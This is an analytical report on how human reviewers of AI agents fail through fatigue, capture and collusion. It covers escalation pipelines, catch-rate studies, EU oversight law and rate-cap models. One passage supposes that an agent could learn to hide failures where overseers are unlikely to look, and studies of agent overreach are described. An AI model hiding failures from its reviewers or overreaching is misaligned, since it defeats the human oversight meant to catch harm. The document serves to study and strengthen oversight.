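# Fatigue, Capture and Collusion among the Human Reviewers of AI Agents

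## How an escalation pipeline works and what it asks of the reviewer

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps and acts on other systems, for example by sending email, editing files, running code or moving money. Some of these actions can cause irreversible harm, so many organisations make the agent stop before a risky or uncertain step and pass the decision to a person. This hand-over is usually called escalation. The reviewer is the person who approves, rejects or changes the proposed action. The guard is the rule or model that sorts actions into those that run automatically and those that wait for the reviewer. People often call the whole arrangement "human in the loop".

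Turan (2026) points out in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that common toolkits for building agents include a ready-made function for pausing them, and that the hard part is deciding what to stop. Turan also objects that much work on guards assumes the reviewer is always available and reliable. Reviewers get tired. They can come to depend on the people whose work they check, or to think like them, and reviewers who share a queue can stop judging independently. Following one case from start to finish shows where each of these problems arises.

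### One payment, from proposal to log

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle invoices. An invoice for €18,400 arrives from a supplier the company has never paid, and the agent proposes to pay it. The stages this proposal passes through come from designs published in 2026, most of them drafts or prototypes. The designs specify what the software should do but contain little information about how well people review when using it.

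The pipeline starts with the agent's proposed action. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a design for controlling agents inside companies, records a proposed action in seven fields. In the invoice example, these are the agent's identity (the invoice agent), the operation (a payment), the resource it affects (the company's bank account), the purpose (settling a particular invoice), the context (the amount and the supplier's details), the evidence submitted (a copy of the invoice with its purchase order) and the time (today's date).

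The guard then assesses the record. Turan's system gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and runs anything below a chosen threshold without review. Fixed rules score the clear cases and a language model scores the rest. The threshold largely determines how much work reaches people. On Turan's test set of 125 coding-agent actions, 88 percent of the safe actions went to a human at a threshold of 10, and 26 percent did at 35. *VeriWeave Govern* uses rules with three outcomes (allow, review, deny). A prohibition overrides any permission, and an action goes to review if required evidence is missing or no rule covers it. For payments, the *Agent Governance Protocol* from BIAN, a banking standards body, has the guard check spending thresholds and vendor controls before the agent can call any payment system. These checks could flag an unfamiliar supplier, for example.

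The invoice then waits for a human decision. Sato (2026) describes this stage in the most detail in *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems*, an individual draft with no formal standing submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. In Sato's scheme, a controller outside the agent freezes the session. The agent cannot opt out, and it can change nothing under the controller's governance until a human decides or time runs out. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) goes further and allows the agent neither to suppress an escalation nor to generate one. Sato lets an agent escalate by declaring itself uncertain, which seems sensible, though an agent that can escalate at will can also fill the queue.

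Sato's controller sends each case to the first reachable person on an ordered list. This ensures that someone answers, but it also concentrates most of the cases on whoever is listed first. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends naming the owner of each decision before deployment and giving that person the power to stop, revise or narrow the action; without a named owner, no one is accountable for the verdict.

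The reviewer opens the case and finds a summary and some evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that the designers of this screen list the claims the reviewer must establish and attach to each, where possible, something that could show it to be false. For our invoice, the screen might include a company register entry to check that the supplier exists and a signed delivery note to check that the goods arrived. The agent's own explanation counts as evidence only if it makes such a check possible. The same work recommends taking the reviewer's independent judgment before revealing the agent's recommendation, to limit anchoring. In a review of research on human oversight, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

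Sato's list of possible decisions includes approving, approving with constraints, redirecting the agent, terminating the session and deferring. Our reviewer might approve the payment on condition that someone first confirms the bank details by telephone. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) gives a comparable example in which an agent drafts a customer refund. The reviewer rewrites the message, changes the amount and records the reason as goodwill. The new amount crosses a second threshold, so another reviewer joins, and after approval a different agent issues the credit. The protocol stores the human edit as a structured difference from the agent's draft, together with the reviewer's written reason. It also distinguishes a deliberate abstention ("I should not decide this") from a case that timed out.

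Finally, the software carries out the decision and logs it. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, it executes only the act that the person approved, so an agent can't get consent for one payment and send another. The log ties each approval to a named person. Ordinary tools fall short of this. *Right to History* (2026) reports that the pause function in LangGraph, a popular toolkit, leaves no verifiable history. Shahid and colleagues want signed decisions in a log that the software can only add to, so that an auditor could replay the refund weeks later.

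A log of this kind makes a careless approval traceable but does not improve the review itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* concedes that its architecture does not cover the quality of a person's evaluation.

### Two ways to be wrong

A reviewer can approve a harmful action or block a safe one. If the invoice is fraudulent and the reviewer approves it, the company loses €18,400, perhaps for good. If it is genuine and the reviewer blocks it, the supplier gets paid late and complains.

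Turan assigns similarly unequal penalties to the guard's errors: 1 for escalating a safe action, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that the guard should have stopped outright. Turan chose these values rather than measuring them, but they show how much unequal penalties can affect a decision. Suppose that a wrong approval costs our company 50 times as much as a wrong block, and let *p* be the probability that the payment is harmful. The expected cost of approving is 50*p* and that of blocking is 1 − *p*, so approving has the lower expected cost only when *p* is below 1/51, or about 2 percent. A reviewer who is 95 percent sure that the invoice is genuine should still hold it, because a 5 percent chance of harm is above that threshold.

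The same logic applies one stage earlier, at the guard. With Turan's costs and a deliberately difficult test set, the guard's lowest-cost policy was to escalate almost everything. A cautious guard avoids high-cost errors by passing the decisions to the reviewer, who may then make those errors instead.

Wrongly blocking an action isn't always less harmful than wrongly approving it, however. In one of Sato's examples, an agent must reroute network traffic during congestion, at the risk of degrading service to an important customer. All routing changes on the affected segment stop while the case is pending, so a slow or mistaken refusal prolongs the disruption. The harm from each kind of mistake has to be estimated for the particular workflow.

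Reviewers probably also hear more about payments they wrongly held up than about fraud they approved, because unpaid suppliers will call to complain, while fraudsters have no reason to report the mistake. This would push reviewers towards approval even if nobody intended it.

Whether a payment was fraudulent usually becomes clear eventually. Turan therefore excludes banking fraud from the model, since one can compare both the guard's and the human's judgments with the known outcome and use whichever predicts better. Many other agent actions have no later outcome that shows whether they were harmful, and reviewers may disagree about what counts as harmful. Turan had a language model play three reviewers (cautious, pragmatic and strict on compliance) and label the same 125 actions. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete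 agreement. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, compared with 45 for the cautious one. Because these reviewers were simulated, agreement among people could be higher or lower.

### What the design takes for granted

Even with a well-tuned guard and a complete log, the pipeline protects the company only if reviewers pay attention, are independent of the people and systems they review, and judge honestly and separately from one another.

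Reviewing an agent demands a lot of attention. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the reviewer has to assess each decision as an expert in the task, anticipate unintended outcomes, follow the agent's plan over many steps, and remember what it has already done. Often the reviewer is also the agent's user and has their own job to finish. Fatigue makes this attention hard to sustain. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), repeated approval requests can erode scrutiny until review becomes reflexive, and this can begin long before any visible failure.

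Capture can take away a reviewer's independence even when the reviewer is alert and reads every page. The invoice reviewer may work for the purchasing manager who wants the supplier paid by Friday, or may have spent a year alongside the team that built the agent and absorbed the team's view of what a normal invoice looks like. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes a checklist for consequential agent actions, in which one item covers what evidence the checker uses, how the checker is independent from the actor, and whether the checker can stop the action. The evidence matters because a reviewer who knows only what the agent's summary contains has no independent view of the payment, wherever they sit in the organisation.

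Collusion breaks the last assumption, that reviewers judge honestly and separately. Two reviewers can explicitly agree to approve each other's cases, or they can collude tacitly, as when the second signs because the first did. Some designs depend heavily on this assumption. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, for example, the software needs several credentials before it can take certain classes of action, and one approval supplies only one of them. Such a rule adds protection only to the extent that the second reviewer would have caught what the first missed.

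Fatigue, capture and collusion all get worse when decisions are concentrated in a few reviewers. Each reviewer handles more cases and so tires sooner. Anyone who wants to influence the outcome has fewer people to win over, and a corrupt or lazy arrangement needs fewer participants. Fewer colleagues see enough cases to notice that something has changed.

### The staffing arithmetic

If a company's agents propose 1,000 actions an hour and its guard escalates 10 percent of them, reviewers receive 100 cases an hour. At two minutes each, those cases take 200 minutes to review, which requires more than three people working without breaks. HackerNoon's *The Oversight Fatigue Problem* does nearly the same calculation, with 50 agents each making 20 tool calls an hour.

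With three reviewers on duty, the team clears 90 cases an hour and the backlog grows by 10. After eight hours, 80 cases are waiting, nearly three hours of work for one person, and under a scheme like Sato's each case keeps an agent session frozen. In theory a fourth reviewer solves the problem, but all four must then spend 50 minutes of every hour reviewing. Round-the-clock cover takes 560 hours of review a week, or 14 people on 40-hour contracts, without allowing for illness or holidays.

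Two minutes is also little time to confirm that an unknown supplier is real. The company would need more than eight reviewers working at once if each case took five minutes, but only one if each took 30 seconds. A manager who looks only at the length of the queue will see the faster pace as a large improvement.

The escalation rate matters as much as the time per case. If nearly all of the 1,000 actions were safe and the guard escalated safe actions at the rates Turan measured, the lower threshold would require about 29 reviewers and the higher one about nine. These figures are pessimistic because Turan's test actions were harder than an ordinary workload. They still illustrate the point in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a percentage does not define an operating policy without the expected number of human cases. Depending on the number of actions, escalating 10 percent could leave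 one reviewer with little to do or give ten reviewers more than they can handle.

Finally, suppose that one in 200 escalated cases is harmful. A reviewer working at a maximum rate of 30 cases an hour will see about one harmful case in a seven-hour shift, after approving about 200 harmless ones. The reviewer's catch rate, the share of harmful escalated actions they stop, depends on what happens in the two minutes spent on each harmful case.

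### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, a class that may or may not include our invoice agent. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency toward "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output.

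Awareness is a modest requirement. Article 14 sets no maximum number of cases per reviewer and no minimum catch rate. Mitchell and colleagues complain more broadly that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but include little on whether anyone can realistically do it at each decision point. Sato presents the frozen session as an implementation of the Act's stop button. It may well serve as one, but a stop button doesn't help when the reviewer no longer sees a reason to press it.

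The Act does require a second person for one class of system, remote biometric identification. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The Act therefore writes the assumption of separate judgment into law, but the article gives no test for whether two verifications were separate.

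None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under the product legislation in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly. However, those intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

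## How repeated approval wears down scrutiny

The AI Act includes a warning to overseers about automation bias, but a reviewer's scrutiny can weaken in at least four other ways. People tend to call all of them fatigue, even though they need different remedies. A break helps a tired reviewer, for example, but not one who hasn't checked an invoice by hand for a year.

### Five processes behind the word "fatigue"

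*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which a person searches many cues for the few that point to a problem. Signal detection theory treats a person's ability to tell harmful cases from harmless ones as separate from the amount of evidence they want before they object. A reviewer may therefore approve a fraudulent invoice either because they noticed nothing wrong or because they had a doubt that seemed too small to act on.

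Tiredness from continuous watching builds up within a shift. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, had observers watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour, and regular rests largely prevented the decline. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises later research that found detection falls further as the signal becomes rarer and the watch longer.

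The popular idea of decision fatigue, that each choice uses up some of a limited supply of self-control, has weaker support. *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) tested it in 23 laboratories and found an effect close to zero. The task was short, so the result doesn't show that long shifts are harmless, but it weakens explanations like the one in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which attributes people's habit of letting coding agents run without approval prompts to decision fatigue. Impatience or habituation would explain the habit equally well.

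Repetition alone causes habituation, which sets in after a few exposures to the same prompt, even in someone who is wide awake. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) used brain imaging and eye tracking to follow people's responses to computer warnings over a working week. Attention dropped as a warning was repeated, and it recovered only partly overnight. Warnings that changed in appearance held attention better.

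*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 about the permission requests of coding agents. It advises toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. Otherwise, a tool that learns from its users' decisions could grant an agent standing permission based on approvals that users gave carelessly.

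Automation bias can appear on the first case, because it requires only a recommendation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right (*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*). Those participants missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed this research and concluded that experts show the bias too and that training and instructions do not prevent it. If that is right, the Act's requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias will achieve little by itself. Withholding the recommendation until the reviewer has formed a view is more promising.

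Rarity itself also makes people miss targets. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people searching cluttered images missed about 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. Haste could explain part of this. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) reported that the effect disappeared when observers could take back an answer. Wolfe's group then found that the effect persisted in harder searches resembling baggage screening, even when observers could correct their answers.

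*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports the same pattern among people who label data. As the cases they were looking for became more common, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, probably because they needed less evidence to flag a case. In one of its studies, labelers missed more than half of these cases when the prevalence was 10 percent. Harmful cases are much rarer for our invoice reviewer, at one in 200. The direct remedy is to make bad cases more frequent, which is one purpose of planting test cases in the queue.

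Skill fades over months in people who no longer do the underlying work. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that the operator who takes over when the machine fails has had little recent practice and has to handle the hardest cases. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures, which are closer to a reviewer's skills than hand-flying is.

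A more recent study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), examined colonoscopies that Polish doctors performed without AI help, before and after their clinics introduced AI. The doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of the procedures before and 22.4 percent after. The study was observational, and changes in the patients could explain some of the drop. Regular practice without AI is the obvious way to restore lost skill, but people who learn a job alongside an agent may never have developed it. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which students with coding agents got further with their tasks at first but understood the code less well.

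Because these processes overlap, a company can't tell from a falling catch rate alone which one is responsible. It could find out by changing one condition at a time. Tiredness is the likely cause if performance recovers every morning, and habituation is the likely cause if it recovers when the screen looks different. The company could test for automation bias by hiding the agent's recommendation, and for lost skill by occasionally having reviewers do a batch of work unaided.

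### Approval rates and catch rates

Anthropic has published figures on how often users approve the actions of Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, the program used to ask users before running a command or changing a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97 percent and interpreted it as a sign that many users click through by reflex.

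An approval rate can't establish that repeated approval wears down scrutiny. If 97 of 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97 of them, and Anthropic concedes that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. It also points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes, against 3 percent of individual actions. People certainly engage with plans, but they can reject one out of taste or because Claude misread the request, so the gap reflects both how closely users look and how much they find to dislike.

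Users' settings are better evidence because they record people opting out of review. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users have switched off permission checks at some point or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with checks off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic usage study in which new users let about 20 percent of sessions run entirely without approval, and the share grows as users gain experience.

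*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the action, for instance because it named a script without showing what the script would do. Closer attention to those prompts would have helped little. Some reports fall into both groups.

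Measuring scrutiny requires showing people actions known to be bad and counting how many they stop. Anthropic hired a research vendor to do this with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

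The testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous prompts early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This is close to a direct measurement of scrutiny wearing down, but each tester saw one dangerous prompt, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking fastest from the start. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing the prompts with its classifier. In its earlier, more cautious evaluation, the classifier had missed 17 percent of 52 real overeager actions, and Anthropic called the classifier arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

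Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, reports a far higher figure. In this study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreach.

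Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions and only had to supervise, whereas Anthropic's testers also had coding tasks to finish. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study deserved a refusal, compared with one prompt per session in Anthropic's test, which is closer to a real review queue. An action also need not be dangerous to count as overreach in Yan's study. Thirty of the 34 participants who judged every action let the agent call the airport, which many people would consider helpful.

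Yan's other result gives reason to doubt that fewer prompts will restore scrutiny. A second group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18. Yet they approved 66.8 percent of the overreach they saw, compared with 40.3 percent among people who judged everything. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel protected. The comparison isn't fully random, because each person's rules determined which prompts they saw, and a session of about 11 minutes is too short to measure fatigue.

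People also catch large errors more often than small ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 29 percent of the two-point errors and 55 percent of the four-point errors.

### Four hundred reviewers of AI-written code

Experiments of this kind last minutes or hours, but *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed reviewers for up to seven months. It used records from GitHub, the site where many programmers share code, to study pull requests from AI coding agents. A pull request is a proposed change that someone reviews before it becomes part of a project. The analysis covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people, who each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests during 2025.

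Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and split them in half. Reviewers approved 30.1 percent of pull requests in the early half and 36.8 percent in the late half. When the researchers instead divided the reviews into ten stages of experience, approval rose from 27.9 percent in the first stage to 42.4 percent in the last. This increase is larger because it compares only the two ends of the same trend. The first five stages average 29.3 percent and the last five 36.7 percent, nearly the same as the split-half result.

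Reviewers also wrote less. Inline comments, which attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22 percent, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues interpret the combination as habituation under a growing workload, in which pull requests wait longer and reviewers then inspect them less.

The rise in approval is statistically solid, but its interpretation is much less certain, mainly because the study did not measure code quality. All four main agents received updates during 2025. If their code improved, a reviewer who worked exactly as hard as before would have approved more of it.

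Yu and colleagues acknowledge this but use the comments to argue against it. They suggest that a reviewer whose trust had risen for good reason would approve more while inspecting just as closely, yet comments tended to fall most among the reviewers whose approval rose most (a correlation of −0.556). But comments mostly record the problems a reviewer found. Better code would give reviewers less to comment on and more to approve, which would produce the same correlation with no loss of attention. The 13.5 hours don't show how closely reviewers inspected the code either, since nearly all of that time may have passed before anyone opened the file.

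The study's checks on alternative explanations also have limits. The median size of pull requests stayed flat, but they could still have become better written. A regression attributes the rise to each reviewer's accumulated experience rather than to the date. But each reviewer's experience grows over time, and a median of 17 reviews per person provides little data to separate the two effects.

Approval rates rose for 52 percent of reviewers, fell for 28 percent and stayed the same for 20 percent. Much of this variation could be chance, so the 28 percent can't be treated as a group who resisted habituation. A reviewer with 17 reviews has about eight in each half, so one extra approval moves their rate for that half by about 12 percentage points. A rough calculation suggests that chance alone would give such reviewers' shifts a standard deviation of about 23 points, and the observed figure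 across the sample was 25. The data support an average drift towards approval but can hardly show which reviewers drifted.

*Habituation at the Gate* also calls the shift both agent-specific and reviewer-general, two labels that seem to conflict. It uses the first because approval of human-written code did not rise as well. In January 2025, reviewers in the same repositories approved 30.7 percent of agents' pull requests and 37.8 percent of people's, but by June their approval rate was about 10 percentage points higher for agents than for people. It uses the second because people who reviewed several agents became more lenient towards Codex, Copilot and Devin by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 points.

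The two descriptions are compatible if reviewers grew more lenient towards AI-written code in general, but an improvement across coding agents would produce the same pattern. The evidence that the agents are similar is also weak. Among all repeat reviewers, the rise was 9.1 points for Copilot, 3.8 for Devin and 1.8 for Codex, and only Copilot's was clearly different from zero.

Other evidence fits the worrying interpretation without proving it. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which pull requests written partly by AI were merged faster than purely human ones and received fewer comments and reviews. Even so, the reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* approved well under half of what they saw, and only five of the 400 approved everything. Researchers could settle the question by comparing how many defects got past early and late reviews, or by planting known defects.

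### Degraded reviewers or sensible ones?

Mitchell and colleagues take the pessimistic view further. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because extended use of AI systems weakens the abilities that oversight needs. In their account, a person who hands work to an agent gets less practice in weighing evidence and loses track of the situation, and spending the day approving prompts encourages quick judgments. As a result, when something rare goes wrong, the person who has to intervene is the one least prepared to understand it.

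Developers often train and evaluate agents on signals such as user approval, so reviewers' fatigue can feed back into how agents behave. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review even harder. An agent that could predict what its overseer was unlikely to inspect might even hide failures there. All of this can happen without anyone intending it if reviewers approve actions whether or not they have examined them.

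Mitchell and colleagues' position paper presents the loop as a possibility and does not measure it. The evidence for the rest is uneven. It includes preliminary brain recordings from people who wrote essays with a language model, and developers' own accounts of losing touch with their code. Much of it concerns people who delegated the work. It therefore supports the claim that delegation erodes ability better than the claim that review does, because a reviewer who looks up suppliers in the company register all day is still practising that skill. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise.

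The strongest reason to doubt their alarm is that checking less can be the right response to a better agent. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works this out with a model of a person checking AI drafts. Let *q* be the share of drafts with a defect and κ the average number of minutes it takes to find one. After *V* minutes of checking, the chance that an existing defect remains unfound is e^(−*V*/κ). A defect costs *R* minutes to repair if the checker finds it and a larger number, *c*, if it gets through. The expected cost of checking and its consequences is therefore

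*V* + *q*[*R*(1 − e^(−*V*/κ)) + *c* e^(−*V*/κ)].

This is lowest at *V* = κ ln(*q*/*q*†), where *q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*). When the error rate is below *q*†, no amount of checking is worth the time.

In Lijo's example, finding a defect takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 and missing it loses 600, so *q*† is 0.85 percent. The best checking time is about 12 minutes if 10 percent of drafts are defective, and less than a minute if 1 percent are. In both cases, 0.85 percent of drafts go out with a defect. A worker who cuts checking from 12 minutes to one as the agent improves therefore lets through no more defects than before, but an observer who saw only the drop in effort might attribute it to habituation.

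Under the same model, the best checking time can be far longer than a company allows. Suppose missing our fraudulent invoice costs €18,400, a reviewer's time costs €1 a minute and one case in 200 is harmful. With Lijo's other figures unchanged, the reviewer should spend 14 or 15 minutes on each case. The two minutes in the staffing plan would catch about a third of the fraud. These inputs are invented, but the example shows that how much checking is rational depends on the stakes as much as on the error rate.

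Good review also depends on knowing the agent's error rate. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who believes an agent errs one-tenth as often as it really does can spend about 12 fewer minutes on each case, but lets through ten times as many defects and loses 33.5 minutes once the consequences are included. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer, not on people. When told that the drafts were ten times more accurate than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and missed an error in 22.5 percent of briefs, up from none.

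Reviewers are unlikely to learn an agent's true error rate from approving its work. A reviewer who approves without looking learns nothing from the approval unless damage surfaces later. Lijo calculates that it takes 352 carefully checked, defect-free drafts to show with 95 percent confidence that an error rate is below 0.85 percent. Fifty such drafts show only that it is below about 6 percent, though by then a reviewer may already feel that they know the agent well.

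The little direct evidence on people suggests that their scrutiny depends on recent events rather than a stable estimate of risk. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants worked with an agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and *Looks Fine to Me* calls the pattern suggestive. Participants were often highly confident after missing a defect, and seeing the outcome of the previous round did not correct their confidence.

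If ordinary users behave like Anthropic's testers, whose catch rate was 13.6 percent, their inattention is also hard to justify as rational. A clearly dangerous command takes seconds to read. With a search time of six seconds and Lijo's other values, checking is worthwhile whenever more than about one command in 5,900 is dangerous. The testers had nothing to lose, so their inattention may have been reasonable, but it would not be for a developer with a production database.

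The rational account therefore explains why people check less as agents improve, and much of that decline probably does no harm. But it doesn't show that reviewers will catch rare errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that greater accuracy makes the remaining errors rarer and so easier for a human inspector to miss. It cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. Mitchell and colleagues may overstate how much damage reviewing does, but their worry about rare cases holds even if reviewers lose no skill.

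### Making the reviewer judge first

One way to interrupt quick approval is a cognitive forcing function, a step in a procedure that makes someone think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and the rule that a doctor must name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. For our invoice, the screen could show the documents and require the reviewer to record "pay" or "hold" with a reason before it displays the agent's recommendation.

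Mitchell and colleagues list other versions, in which the reviewer can choose whether to see the AI's answer, or a high-stakes case can come with a question such as what evidence would change the reviewer's mind. Recording a judgment first also lets the company later compare it with the agent's and see how often the reviewer gave way.

The best-known trial is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Participants replaced ingredients in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only on request. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it. Participants liked the most effective designs least, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

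Explanations have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. This fits Lijo's model, in which reducing the effort of checking is one of the few changes that let fewer defects through. For the invoice, a link to the supplier's register entry would probably help the reviewer more than a paragraph about why the agent considers the supplier genuine.

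Forcing functions don't always work. *AI Watchdog* also cites a trial in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among participants who don't much like effortful thinking. Most of the evidence for forcing functions comes from single decisions with a clear right answer. It may not apply to serious and uncertain cases, where a reviewer who can't tell which answer is right gains less from pausing.

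Asking reviewers for an initial judgment may also become less effective with repetition. A question that makes a reviewer think at first can become another box to fill within a week, and single-session trials can't rule this out. Asking for the judgment doesn't reduce tiredness and may add to it. It could slow the loss of skill, because reviewers keep practising their judgment, but that needs testing over months.

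Recording a first judgment also takes time. If it adds one minute to a two-minute review, the company with 100 cases an hour needs five reviewers working without a break instead of a little more than three. Applying the step only to large or irreversible payments would reduce the extra work, as long as the guard can pick those payments out. The designer also has to resist users' preferences to some extent, because the version they find least annoying is likely to change their decisions least.

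## Review capacity and rate caps

A rate cap limits how many cases a reviewer receives in a given period. A company that sets one must also decide what its agents should do when they produce more cases than the cap allows. Choosing a sensible cap requires knowing how quickly people's judgment worsens as cases pile up, but researchers have mostly assumed an answer instead of measuring it.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

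Turan offers the simplest model. Let *ℓ* be the number of cases a reviewer has handled so far and *C* their capacity. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance that they stop a harmful action at that point, is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(*r*_min, 1 − slope × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)),

with a slope of 0.02 and an *r*_min of 0.2. Up to the capacity, the reviewer catches everything. Each further case lowers the catch rate by two percentage points until it settles at 20 percent, 40 cases later. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 has an even chance of catching a harmful action at case 50 and a one-in-five chance from case 65 onwards.

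Turan applied this formula to the 125 coding-agent actions described earlier. For each guard setting, the simulation adds the harmful actions the guard lets run to those the reviewer is expected to approve. Safety rises with the escalation rate at first, because the guard makes fewer mistakes of its own, then falls as the extra reviews tire the reviewer. Turan calls this pattern an inverted U.

| Reviewer's capacity (cases) | Safest escalation rate | Harm let through at that rate | Harm let through at full escalation |
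|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The shares of harm are high even at the best settings. Turan attributes this to running a weak guard on a hard test set, and claims only that the shape of the curve is reliable.

An invented example shows where the shape comes from. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions in a shift, 10 of them harmful and evenly spread, and the reviewer has a capacity of 25. If the guard escalates all 100, the harmful actions arrive as cases 5, 15, 25 and so on to 95. The reviewer will catch the first three. The chance of a miss is then 20 percent at case 35, 40 percent at case 45, 60 percent at case 55 and 80 percent at each of the last four, for a total of 4.4 expected misses.

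Now suppose the guard escalates only 40 actions, including nine of the ten harmful ones, so one harmful action runs without review. The reviewer works beyond capacity for the last 15 cases and misses about half a harmful action on average, which brings the total that get through to about 1.5. If the guard escalates 25 actions, including seven harmful ones, the reviewer misses nothing, but three harmful actions run without review.

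The middle policy does best because going from 40 escalations to 100 gives the reviewer only one more harmful action to catch, an increase of 11 percent, but lowers the average catch rate from about 94 percent to 56 percent. Extra escalation helps only if the number of harmful actions under review rises by a larger proportion than the catch rate falls.

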